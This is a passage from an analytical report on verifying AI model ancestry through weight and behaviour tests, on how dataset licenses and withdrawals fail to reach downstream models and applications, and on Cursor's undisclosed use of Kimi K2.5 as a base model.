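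The robust version no longer gives an exact p-value, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be. To try to defeat the test, the researchers retrained one of the 32 main processing blocks of a Llama 2 descendant from scratch, repeating this for each block in turn. The test detected the relationship every time. It also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test indicated which layers of the larger model had gone into the smaller one.

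If Tern had left Alder-7B out of its record, a test like this could expose the omission. It would not detect Quarry-Large, which supplied text but no weights. The test also can't distinguish between parent, child and sibling models.

### Starting weights and fine-tuning paths

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to recover more of the family tree. Their method needs the weights of the possible parent (*θ*_P) and the suspected child (*θ*_C), and also the starting weights from which someone trained the parent (*θ*_0). From these, the tester builds an artificial model:

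*θ*_Δ = *θ*_0 + *θ*_P − *θ*_C

The artificial model is meant to capture what fine-tuning changed or erased. If the child came from the parent, the child's remaining knowledge and the artificial model's knowledge should together match the parent's. For language models, Shang and colleagues put 300 questions to all three models and collect five answers to each question. They convert the answers into lists of numbers, and a small trained network combines the child's list with the artificial model's. The score is the similarity between the combined list and the parent's.

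The scores fall with each generation. In one group of image classifiers, most parent-child pairs scored around 0.83 to 0.88. Grandparents scored around 0.55, great-grandparents around 0.4, and unrelated models mostly below 0.2. A tester could therefore reject a maker's false claim that its model is the direct parent of another, even if it is actually the grandparent.

On language models, the method detected 97% of true relationships in a Llama 3.1 family and raised false alarms on 2% of unrelated pairs. In a Qwen 2.5 family, it detected 99% and raised false alarms on 1%. An earlier method that Shang and colleagues tested for comparison detected about 80% in both families and raised false alarms on 33% and 21%, respectively.

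These false-alarm rates come from small collections of models with known parents, and the rates could be different for a new model family. Shang and colleagues also offer a proof that only true descendants can pass their test, but it assumes that the difference between two unrelated models lacks the structure that fine-tuning produces. This assumption is close to what they need to prove, so their experiments are better evidence than the proof.

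Another difficulty is that the test requires the parent model's starting weights, which developers rarely publish. For the Llama family, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point and treated its fine-tuned versions as the parents, so they tested whether a model came from a particular fine-tuned version, not whether it came from Llama 3.1 8B. Testing Tern's model against Alder-7B would require the random weights Alder-7B had before training.

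Training doesn't completely erase those random numbers, and one group has used the remaining traces to identify hardware. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) describes a November report by the nonprofit Unemployment Labs on six open models from Chinese companies. A chip uses many parallel threads to fill a new model with random numbers, and the number of threads affects where each number goes. In all six models, the surviving pattern fits Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US license for export to China. The group confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two models, and fully ruled out an AMD alternative for only one. Even if the finding is right, it concerns the chips that created the starting weights and doesn't establish where those chips were, who owned them or whether the companies also used them for training.

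### Cisco's toolkit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is easier to use than either of these research methods. It runs on an ordinary processor, and can either compare two models or search a catalog of about 150 base models for a likely parent. The software first compares the two models' architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines five signals from the weights into a score between 0 and 1:

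| Signal | What the software compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the models' internal representations of selected tokens relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of those representations, which partly reflect how common each token was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that keep values at a steady scale and change little in fine-tuning |
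| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | Samples of the weights in corresponding layers |

The score ignores similarities between tokenizers, because developers often reuse another model's tokenizer when they train new weights from scratch.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, including difficult cases such as independent copies of a popular design. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, or four errors in 111 pairs. The published precision (98.1%) and recall (94.6%) imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. The kit recognized all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized models, including those another organization had released under a new name.

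Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into four narrower layers or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. This explains the related models the test missed better than the false match.

The accuracy figure is probably a little too high. Cisco weighted each signal using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one used to measure accuracy, so the kit may do worse on unfamiliar models.

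The architecture check is more worrying because, in version 1.0.0, a close enough match in architecture produces the verdict "Confirmed Match" without any comparison of weights. By that rule, the two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random starts would presumably count as a match. Cisco itself says that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. But it also reports that the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction with the same architecture, so the check may be stricter in practice than it sounds. A careful user would still check the weight score as well as the verdict.

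### Testing a model through its answers

When a company runs a model only on its own servers, outsiders can't examine the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could still check whether the company is using a descendant of the developer's own model. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written on again, leaving traces of the old text. Similarly, language models retain texts from late in training better than earlier ones, but the earlier ones still have some effect.

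Developers usually shuffle their training texts into a random order. To run the test, the developer takes a sample of these texts and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. If the suspect model descends from the developer's, texts that came later in training should tend to get higher probabilities. An unrelated model may have learned from the same texts, but its probabilities can't reflect this developer's random order. The test therefore gives an exact p-value for much the same reason as the hidden-unit test, with shuffled texts in place of shuffled units.

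The correlation between a text's position and its probability was usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Some sentences are also easier to predict than others, whatever the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an unrelated model's results, which cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, using about 100,000 tokens per test for Pythia and five million for OLMo. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, all small Pythia models, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Someone could therefore evade the test by damaging a model this badly, but would then have little reason to use it.

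The test also turned up an apparent error in EleutherAI's documentation for Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model many researchers use to study how training works. The documentation lists the training data as a version of The Pile without duplicates, but the order of the texts strongly suggests (with a p-value of 10^−60) that EleutherAI used the version with duplicates. Nobody had an obvious motive to mislead researchers about this, and tests like this one can catch honest mistakes in a written record as well as deliberately false claims.

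The evidence is much weaker when a developer has only text that the suspect model may have written, such as posts from a social media account. One version of the test counts phrases that also occur in the training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this second version mostly on toy models with three million weights.

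All of these tests need training data, so a user who wants to identify an unfamiliar model's parent can test only candidates whose developers have published their data in order. A developer that keeps its data private can still run the tests on its own model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such a developer could publish just part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could check its accusation without seeing the rest of the data.

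### Shared mistakes

In *STEMMA*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test for ancestry without training data by looking for wrong answers that two models share. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam and keep 40 on which the possible parent makes a distinctive mistake. The parent must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. They then give the suspect model the 40 questions and measure how often it makes the same mistakes.

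Selecting the questions made it much easier to tell a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with its parent 32 times, and a model of separate origin agreed with that parent 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned model agreed 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of public models, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set to allow false matches on 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related ones, and the best of four rival methods identified 19.4%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the rivals, because many of the parent models received plain text while the suspected descendants received chat-style prompts, and this mismatch affects the rivals more. When every model received plain text, Stemma identified 89.8% and the best rival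 81.6%. In another trial, the researchers changed how a model was deployed, for example by giving it a role to play or documents to consult. Stemma still identified 93.5% of related pairs, again with 1% false matches.

A 1% false-match rate is low enough for checking one suspected ancestor but too high for a broad search. Someone who compares a model with 1,000 unrelated candidates should expect about ten false matches. A p-value of one in 100 million would still be highly significant after correcting for that many comparisons. The 1% rate is also an estimate from 672 unrelated pairs, so it is based on only six or seven false matches.

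Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a company could deliberately evade Stemma. Evasion might not be hard, because the questions come from a public exam and the company could change how its model answers that kind of question. A tester could respond by writing new questions and keeping them private. The researchers advise against using Stemma as the sole basis for an accusation.

### Similarity as evidence

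Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution* defines two models as related only if a chain of copying, training, distillation or conversion connects their weights. A shared architecture, tokenizer or training set doesn't count. Even Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B are unrelated under this definition, because Meta trained each from scratch.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a relationship:

- Official documentation that names the parent and the method.
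- Verification of the weights themselves, for example by matching hashes, comparing layers or repeating the conversion.
- Analysis by a third party that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

Cisco doesn't treat statistical similarity alone as enough to label two models as related. Similarity can prompt an investigation or support other evidence, but if the evidence remains unclear, the reviewer labels the models as independent. Cisco reasons that a false match can lead directly to a licensing accusation, while other checks may catch a missed relationship later.

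This is a sensible default for accusing someone of copying. It is less suitable for a buyer who wants to know whether a model might contain a known flaw, because overlooking a real relative could do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection. The boundary between verification and similarity is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues' test compares layers, which Cisco accepts as verification, but its result is a statistic. If reviewers treat such results only as evidence of similarity, they will often rely on the maker's documentation, which the tests were supposed to make less necessary.

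### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues tested whether two kinds of fingerprint still reveal a model's ancestry after another company has retrained and renamed it. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and others on its own. NVIDIA's documentation identifies which is which, so the researchers could check their measurements against each model's known ancestry.

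Cisco's fingerprint covered a catalog of 184 models and used the kit's five-signal weight score without the architecture check. VAIL's covered a catalog of 1,159 models and was based on their behavior. VAIL runs the same input through each model, takes the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and condenses their pattern into a list of numbers. This requires more access than Stemma, which uses only written answers.

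For each Nemotron model, the researchers found its nearest neighbors, meaning the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalog or the 100 most similar in VAIL's. They then calculated what share of these neighbors were Qwen models. VAIL's catalog includes 27 Nemotron models with documented Qwen weights, and on average 28.1% of their neighbors were Qwen models. Qwen models make up 14.9% of the catalog as a whole, so a random set of 100 would contain about 15 of them. Dividing the observed share by the expected share gives the enrichment:

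28.1% / 14.9% = 1.89

Qwen models were thus 1.89 times as common among the neighbors as chance would predict. For the 22 Qwen-based models in Cisco's catalog, the ratio is 20.9% / 12.0%, or 1.74. The table compares all three groups of Nemotron models.

| Documented base weights | Models (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbors (Cisco) | Enrichment (Cisco) | Models (VAIL) | Qwen share of neighbors (VAIL) | Enrichment (VAIL) |
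|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 1.74 | 27 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 0.99 | 10 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 9 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

Both methods put the groups in the order expected from the documentation. Chance is a poor explanation, because when the researchers randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times, they almost never got an ordering as strong. The 95% confidence intervals for the Qwen-based group are clearly above 1, at 1.46 to 2.02 for Cisco and 1.53 to 2.24 for VAIL. These intervals may be too narrow, because several of the models are variants from the same series. For all the Nemotron models together, Cisco's result was weaker (1.27, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.56).

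Other companies' models didn't show the same pattern. Google's had Qwen neighbors at exactly the expected rate in VAIL's catalog and slightly below that rate in Cisco's, while Meta's had far fewer than expected in both. So the size of the Qwen family alone doesn't explain the Nemotron result.

The methods give different results for the models that NVIDIA built on its own weights. These models are no closer to Qwen than chance would predict by Cisco's measure, but noticeably closer by VAIL's. One possible reason is that NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which can pass on a model's tendencies but not its weights. If so, VAIL's measure detected an influence that a weight comparison would miss. But Chang and colleagues can't rule out more ordinary explanations, such as differences between the two catalogs or chance variation among so few models.

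Individual models also varied widely around these averages. In Cisco's catalog, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% in both the Qwen-based and NVIDIA groups. With VAIL, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbors. Someone who knew only an unfamiliar model's Qwen share often couldn't tell which group it belonged to. This may be partly because the researchers counted Qwen-based Nemotron models as NVIDIA models, so a Qwen-based Nemotron model surrounded by others like it would have a low Qwen share.

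The study is therefore good evidence that ancestry leaves a measurable trace after retraining and renaming. But NVIDIA had disclosed these ancestors, so the study is much weaker evidence that neighbor counts could expose one that a company had hidden.

### Distillation, missing parents and direction

Distillation complicates these tests partly because researchers disagree about whether it counts as descent. Cisco's definition counts a student model as a descendant of its teacher, while Zhu and colleagues treat the two as independent if the student began from its own random weights. Two testers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of models and both be right by their own definitions.

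The evidence on detecting distillation is mixed. Shang and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a smaller network with a different structure, then distilled that network back into the original structure to compare weights. They detected 76% of relationships when the student's accuracy was 65%, but only 36% when it was 49%. They argue that a thief would want an accurate student and so would have trouble escaping detection. But the original classifier was 90% accurate, so even their best student was a poor copy, and a quarter of the relationships still went undetected. The results are also weak evidence about language models. Tests of behavior may be more promising, and the related pairs in Stemma's trials included some distilled models.

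Heavy restructuring hampers some tests more than others. If two models have different numbers of layers, the Model Provenance Kit may have to drop some of its five signals and rely on the rest. Zhu and colleagues' robust test can match individual layers across models of different sizes, but it takes more expertise to run.

A catalog search also can't identify an ancestor that isn't in the catalog. Cisco's initial release covered about 150 base models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models of all kinds. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained from scratch. Models that companies keep on their own servers can't appear in a catalog of weights unless the companies cooperate.

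Finally, similarity between two models doesn't show which one descends from the other. Chang and colleagues couldn't determine this from their neighbor counts, so they relied on NVIDIA's documentation. Release dates often help, since a model can't descend from one that didn't yet exist. But if two companies fine-tune the same unpublished model, a test may correctly find that their models are related without identifying the common parent.

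## How often license terms and withdrawals reach downstream users

How much effort records, signatures and ancestry tests deserve depends partly on how often a history goes missing. Several research groups have counted, and they agree that a dataset's restrictions seldom appear on the models and applications that depend on it. It is much less certain how often this violates a license. Defenders of open research tend to see a false license label as a clerical error that better forms would fix, while critics think the terms routinely disappear.

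### Labels on hosting sites

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked with legal experts to trace the licenses of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators looked for a license that its creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They then compared their findings with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that indexed research papers with their code and data.

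Each site listed no license for about 70% of the datasets. Usually the creators had stated one somewhere else, and the annotators found no license for only 31%. The sites' labels were often wrong. Hugging Face had a label for 569 of the datasets, and 309 of those labels (54%) put the dataset in a different category from the one the annotators chose. More than half of these errors were definite labels on datasets for which the annotators could find no license from the creators. Mahari and colleagues suspect that people often apply the license on a project's code to its data.

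The most important cases for a user are the 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use. The audit's counts show how many of those restrictions a Hugging Face reader would have seen:

| Label on Hugging Face | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 93 | 22% |
| No license | 217 | 50% |
| Commercial use allowed | 122 | 28% |

Some of the 432 may be less restricted than they look. The annotators counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid training competing models on its outputs, as a non-commercial license. Those terms are a contract, so they may not bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person made with OpenAI's model.

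The initiative later extended its work to speech and video, and compared each dataset's license with the terms of its sources. Only a quarter of the datasets had non-commercial licenses, but over 80% of the content in each medium came from sources with restrictions that the datasets did not document. For over 55% of the content, the dataset's license was inconsistent with the source's restrictions. These restrictions are lost earlier, when someone first collects the material, so a developer who copied every dataset label exactly would still omit them. Both percentages are shares of content, so a few very large scraped collections may account for much of them.

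Little evidence suggests that the gap in the 2023 figures has closed. A 2025 study cited by Jewitt and colleagues found no recognizable license tag on 74.7% of Hugging Face's datasets and 65.0% of its models. That study covered the whole site, including many small experiments that nobody reuses.

### Permissive labels without the license text

Even permissive licenses such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require people to pass on the license text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) scanned the files of datasets, models and GitHub applications labeled with one of these three licenses to check whether they included these texts. A license text counted as present if the scanning software matched at least 90% of it.

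| | Number | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Big organizations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, seven had both texts. The researchers attribute the gap to site design: GitHub programmers are used to putting a license file in the project's main folder, while Hugging Face asks publishers to pick a license in the model card's metadata. This could plausibly explain such a large gap without anyone hiding anything.

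The team also tracked the few notices that existed. The dataset's notice was preserved in 16 of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model. Notices were preserved in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) from a properly documented model to an application. The search looked for the exact wording, so it would have missed a paraphrased credit.

Where the publisher owns the work, Jewitt and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that a user may have no valid permission without the license text. The license's conditions apply to people who make copies, and an owner who chose "MIT" from a menu would have trouble persuading a court that nobody could rely on it. Someone who redistributes a model and removes its notice faces a greater risk. US courts have enforced open-source conditions of this kind, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But many of the applications in the audit probably don't redistribute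 anything. Their code downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs, so the developer may never give anyone a copy.

### Following 232,270 chains

In *Don't Trust the Label*, the study behind several earlier examples, Jewitt and colleagues asked whether the type of license survives from dataset to application. Each of their chains consists of one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that uses the model. They built the chains in four steps:

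1. They read which training datasets each model's publisher had declared in Hugging Face's metadata.
2. They searched GitHub for code that names the model, and analyzed the code's structure to confirm that the program really loads it.
3. They took the dataset's and model's licenses from their Hugging Face labels, and scanned the application's files for its license.
4. They sorted the license names into seven categories, one of them "unknown", and dropped chains with a name they couldn't place.

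This left 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license.

Of the chains that start with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% continue to a model with a definite license. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model has a license that its dataset lacked, and ImageNet-1K alone accounts for 208 such models. Clarifying the license terms of a few well-known datasets would therefore remove much of the uncertainty. License information also gets lost, since about a quarter of the chains with a licensed model end in an application with no license.

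The remaining 87,639 chains have a known license at every step, and 37.5% of them lose at least one category of terms. Permissive terms last from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Every category with stronger obligations, such as share-alike or non-commercial terms, lasts in fewer than 7% of cases, and a permissive license almost always replaces the lost terms.

Different licenses get lost at different points. AI-specific licenses, which can forbid uses such as surveillance, pass from dataset to model 55.8% of the time but from model to application only 4.2% of the time. For example, 314 of the 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing model with such a license, have dropped its terms. Copyleft licenses pass from dataset to model only 0.9% of the time but from model to application 39.0% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had decades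 of practice with copyleft software and have good tools for it.

### The Wikipedia dataset

Volunteers write Wikipedia on the condition that anyone who publishes an adapted version uses the same terms. The Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face lists two licenses with this condition, which the audit classes as copyleft and share-alike. In a typical chain, a developer trains a model on the articles and labels it Apache-2.0. A programmer then uses that model in an application released under an MIT license. Someone who reads both labels would not learn that Wikipedia was involved or what terms its authors set. Of 4,849 chains that start with this dataset, 86 (1.8%) keep both terms to the end.

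This test is stricter than Wikipedia's own terms, which let people reuse most of its text under either of two licenses. An application that kept only one of the two would fail the audit but might still comply with Wikipedia's terms. This probably has little effect on the results, because only 739 of the 15,678 chains with a share-alike dataset (4.7%) keep the share-alike term.

### Habit and double counting

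The 95.1% for permissive licenses may mostly reflect habit rather than respect for their terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 90.6% of the licenses in an earlier audit of about 136,000 GitHub repositories were permissive. If programmers never looked at a model's license and simply used their favorite, permissive terms would still appear to survive about nine times in ten. By the same reasoning, copyleft does better than its raw figure suggests, because programmers who use a copyleft model choose a copyleft license 39% of the time, while only 6.3% of the repository licenses are copyleft. Either some programmers do check the model's license, or those who like copyleft also choose copyleft models.

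Counting chains also gives popular models a lot of weight, because a model with 10 datasets and 100 applications produces 1,000 chains. The sentence model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 21 declared datasets and 1,656 applications, could produce 34,776, or 15% of all chains in the study. The chain count is a reasonable measure of how many applications a bad label affects, but a poor measure of how many developers get labels wrong, because one careless choice can be counted tens of thousands of times.

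The sample is also narrow, because only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models with declared training data can appear in a chain. Builders who declare their data may be more careful than average, in which case the losses would be worse among other models. But companies that keep their data secret may have had lawyers clear it. Jewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether the sample overstates or understates the losses.

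All three chain audits come from the same group at Queen's University in Canada and use similar methods, so they don't independently confirm one another. A smaller Princeton study provides some independent confirmation. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on Microsoft's face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, whose license allowed only non-commercial research. Three of the 21 kept that restriction.

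### Whether anyone has to carry the terms forward

A missing label is only a breach if the license required the next person to keep it, and that is disputed at every step.

Jewitt and colleagues treat datasets without a license as fully reserved to their owners, which is the usual copyright rule. Mahari and colleagues argue that the creators of these datasets have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat them as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. On the second view, many of the chains in the 62.3% have no terms to lose. However, a dataset with no license on its label may still have restrictions. The audit counts ImageNet-1K as unlicensed because of its Hugging Face label, but Peng and colleagues quote terms that allow researchers to use ImageNet "only for noncommercial research and educational purposes".

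It is also unclear whether a model must carry its dataset's license. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which developers asked about this. One reply said that nearly everyone assumes data licenses don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of Keras and PyTorch, two software frameworks that come with models trained on ImageNet, suggested that commercial use was generally fine but wouldn't give an official answer. Mahari and colleagues see more risk for fine-tuning datasets than for scraped web text, because people write fine-tuning datasets to train models, so a developer who claimed fair use would have trouble pointing to a new purpose.

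The July audit is less alarming if models don't have to carry dataset license terms, because most of the lost terms disappear between dataset and model. Only 13.6% of the fully labeled chains lose any terms between model and application, where the law is more settled.

Even at that later step, the result depends heavily on the rules. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found a license conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. They also ran the same links through two other sets of rules:

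| Rules | Links in conflict |
|---|---|
| Their own, which include AI-specific licenses | 35.5% |
| The European Commission's license-compatibility rules | 3.2% |
| Rules from a 2024 study of model reuse | 1.1% |

Applications with a permissive license that use something under an AI-specific license account for 85% of the conflicts under the researchers' own rules. Without them, the conflict rate would be 5.3%. The researchers are right that rules for ordinary software overlook the terms of AI licenses, and many of these licenses do call for developers to include the original terms. But an application can have MIT-licensed code and still respect a ban on surveillance, so the mismatch is stronger evidence of a missing record than of a broken rule. The researchers also calculated that 86.4% of the conflicts would go away if the application's developer chose a different license. That supports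 the defenders' view that much of the problem is bad paperwork, though it is very widespread.

### Datasets after their withdrawal

Withdrawals are harder to communicate to downstream users than license terms. A license can be included with a copy of a dataset, but a maker who withdraws a dataset usually just removes the original download. People who already have the data, or who get it elsewhere, have to learn of the withdrawal some other way.

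| Dataset | What it contained | What its makers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Faces scraped from the web, many of private individuals | Microsoft deleted it in 2019 | The original on two file-sharing and archive sites, five derived datasets and 20 repositories of trained models |
| DukeMTMC | Campus video of about 2,000 students | The authors deleted it in 2019 | Two derived datasets with the original images |
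| Tiny Images | Very small web pictures, some in categories named with slurs | The authors withdrew it in 2020 and asked people to delete their copies | Copies, and the related datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| LAION-5B | Links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures | LAION withdrew it in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024 | Existing copies, and models already trained on it |

Peng and colleagues produced the counts of what remained for the first two datasets by searching for copies and analyzing 946 papers that cited these datasets, a third face dataset or their derivatives. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, so the full numbers are probably several times higher.

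Deleting DukeMTMC did not remove the datasets derived from it, which kept its data in circulation. The original consisted of over 14 hours of video from eight cameras, according to *Duke MTMC*, a page on the dataset-tracking site Exposing.ai. Other researchers had cropped images of individual people from the frames to make DukeMTMC-ReID, which became more popular than the original. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, reported that 135 papers used the Duke data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

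When Microsoft deleted the dataset, it also removed the official copy of the license, which prohibited distributing the dataset or anything derived from it. Anyone who found the faces on another site could no longer check the terms at their source.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six datasets that their makers had changed or withdrawn. Most of the makers said very little about it. When Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, it gave no reason on the dataset's website and told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, someone uploaded the dataset to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents. The lead author of DukeMTMC apologized for violating the university's research ethics rules, but did so in the student newspaper, where computer scientists in other countries were unlikely to see it.

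Tiny Images is the best example of a clear withdrawal notice. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that researchers had cited the dataset's paper over 1,700 times by 2020. The dataset's creators explained the problem, said that the pictures were too small and numerous to check, and asked everyone to stop using them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes how Papers with Code then put a retraction warning on its page for the dataset. But Luccioni and colleagues list Tiny Images among the withdrawn datasets that people still widely shared and used. They also note that nobody systematically rechecked related collections such as CIFAR-10, a standard teaching and test set.

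Some evidence suggests that use eventually declines after a dataset is withdrawn. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 found in earlier work. But the search relied on the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed a project that used a cleaned version called MS1M-ArcFace, or a trained model that didn't mention its data.

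LAION took down LAION-5B after the Stanford finding. Eight months later, in August 2024, it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, from which it said it had removed 2,236 links. The makers of the other three datasets never offered a replacement. Re-LAION-5B helps only people who hear about it and choose to switch, and anyone who had already downloaded the pictures has to find and delete the ones those links pointed to separately. Retraining a finished image generator on the cleaned version would cost far more than that cleanup.

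*Multimodal datasets* (2021) reported serious problems in LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, but called retraction "the path of least resistance" and favored keeping the data available for study under a stricter license that would limit its use outside research. The audits found that few restrictions reach downstream users, so a stricter license would probably not have stopped much commercial use either. Luccioni and colleagues propose a public report for each withdrawal, permanent identifiers for datasets and a central register of their status. A program could then check the datasets in a bill of materials against the register, but it would miss any that builders had not listed.

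### A better measurement

Existing audits show that license terms and warnings usually don't appear downstream, at least in the publicly visible part of the supply chain. It is still unclear whether these omissions usually break an obligation or only leave a poor record, and counting more labels won't settle that question.

A better study would start with a random sample of applications that people use, and count each one once. The researchers would need the builders' own training records, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, because public metadata covers so few models. Ancestry tests could help find base models that the records omit. Lawyers who hadn't seen the downstream labels would then decide which upstream terms applied to each use, considering, for example, whether the developer distributed the model or sold access to it. Finally, ordinary programmers would get a fixed amount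 of time to find those terms. If they missed most of them, the critics would be right that applicable terms are normally lost. If few terms applied in the first place, the defenders could fairly call it a labeling problem.

To track withdrawals, a site could record the hashes of a dataset's files before taking it down, then search other sites for the same files every month. The search would also need software that recognizes altered images, or it would miss cropped versions like DukeMTMC-ReID. Comparing datasets withdrawn with a public warning to those removed without one would give a rough idea of whether warnings work.

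## What happened when builders did not name or own their base model

License audits cover only declared ancestry, so they can't show how often undeclared ancestry is discovered without the builder's help, or whether a builder who doesn't disclose it has wronged anyone. The best available evidence on both questions is a handful of public disputes.

### Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and change programs. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credits the model's better scores to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on much more data, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 had a base model, but Cursor didn't name it.

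A developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn set up a proxy, a program that relays an application's internet traffic, and read what Cursor was sending. One request contained the model's internal name, `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees who examined the model themselves, though they and Fynn may both have investigated it.

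An internal name is weak proof by itself, because engineers can call a model anything. Outsiders could not compare the weights because Cursor had not released them. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, settled the matter within hours by acknowledging the Kimi base, and cofounder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention it "a miss".

Robinson added that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. This helps explain why Composer 2's test results differ from Kimi's. EU guidance also uses shares of computing to decide who counts as a model's provider. But the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the model is independent of Kimi, because Cursor started from Kimi's weights and adjusted them.

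Moonshot AI lets anyone download Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT license. A condition added to the standard text in its license for the K2 models requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display" the Kimi name in its interface. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the condition and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it. Cursor was valued at $29.3 billion, so its revenue was very likely above the threshold.

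Robinson replied that Cursor was following the license, in a post that Dataconomy (2026) reproduces. Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses. Moonshot backed this up on March 20 in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation, and called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership". A model's owner can give one customer different terms from those it offers the public, so the display rule may not have applied to Cursor. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the agreement.

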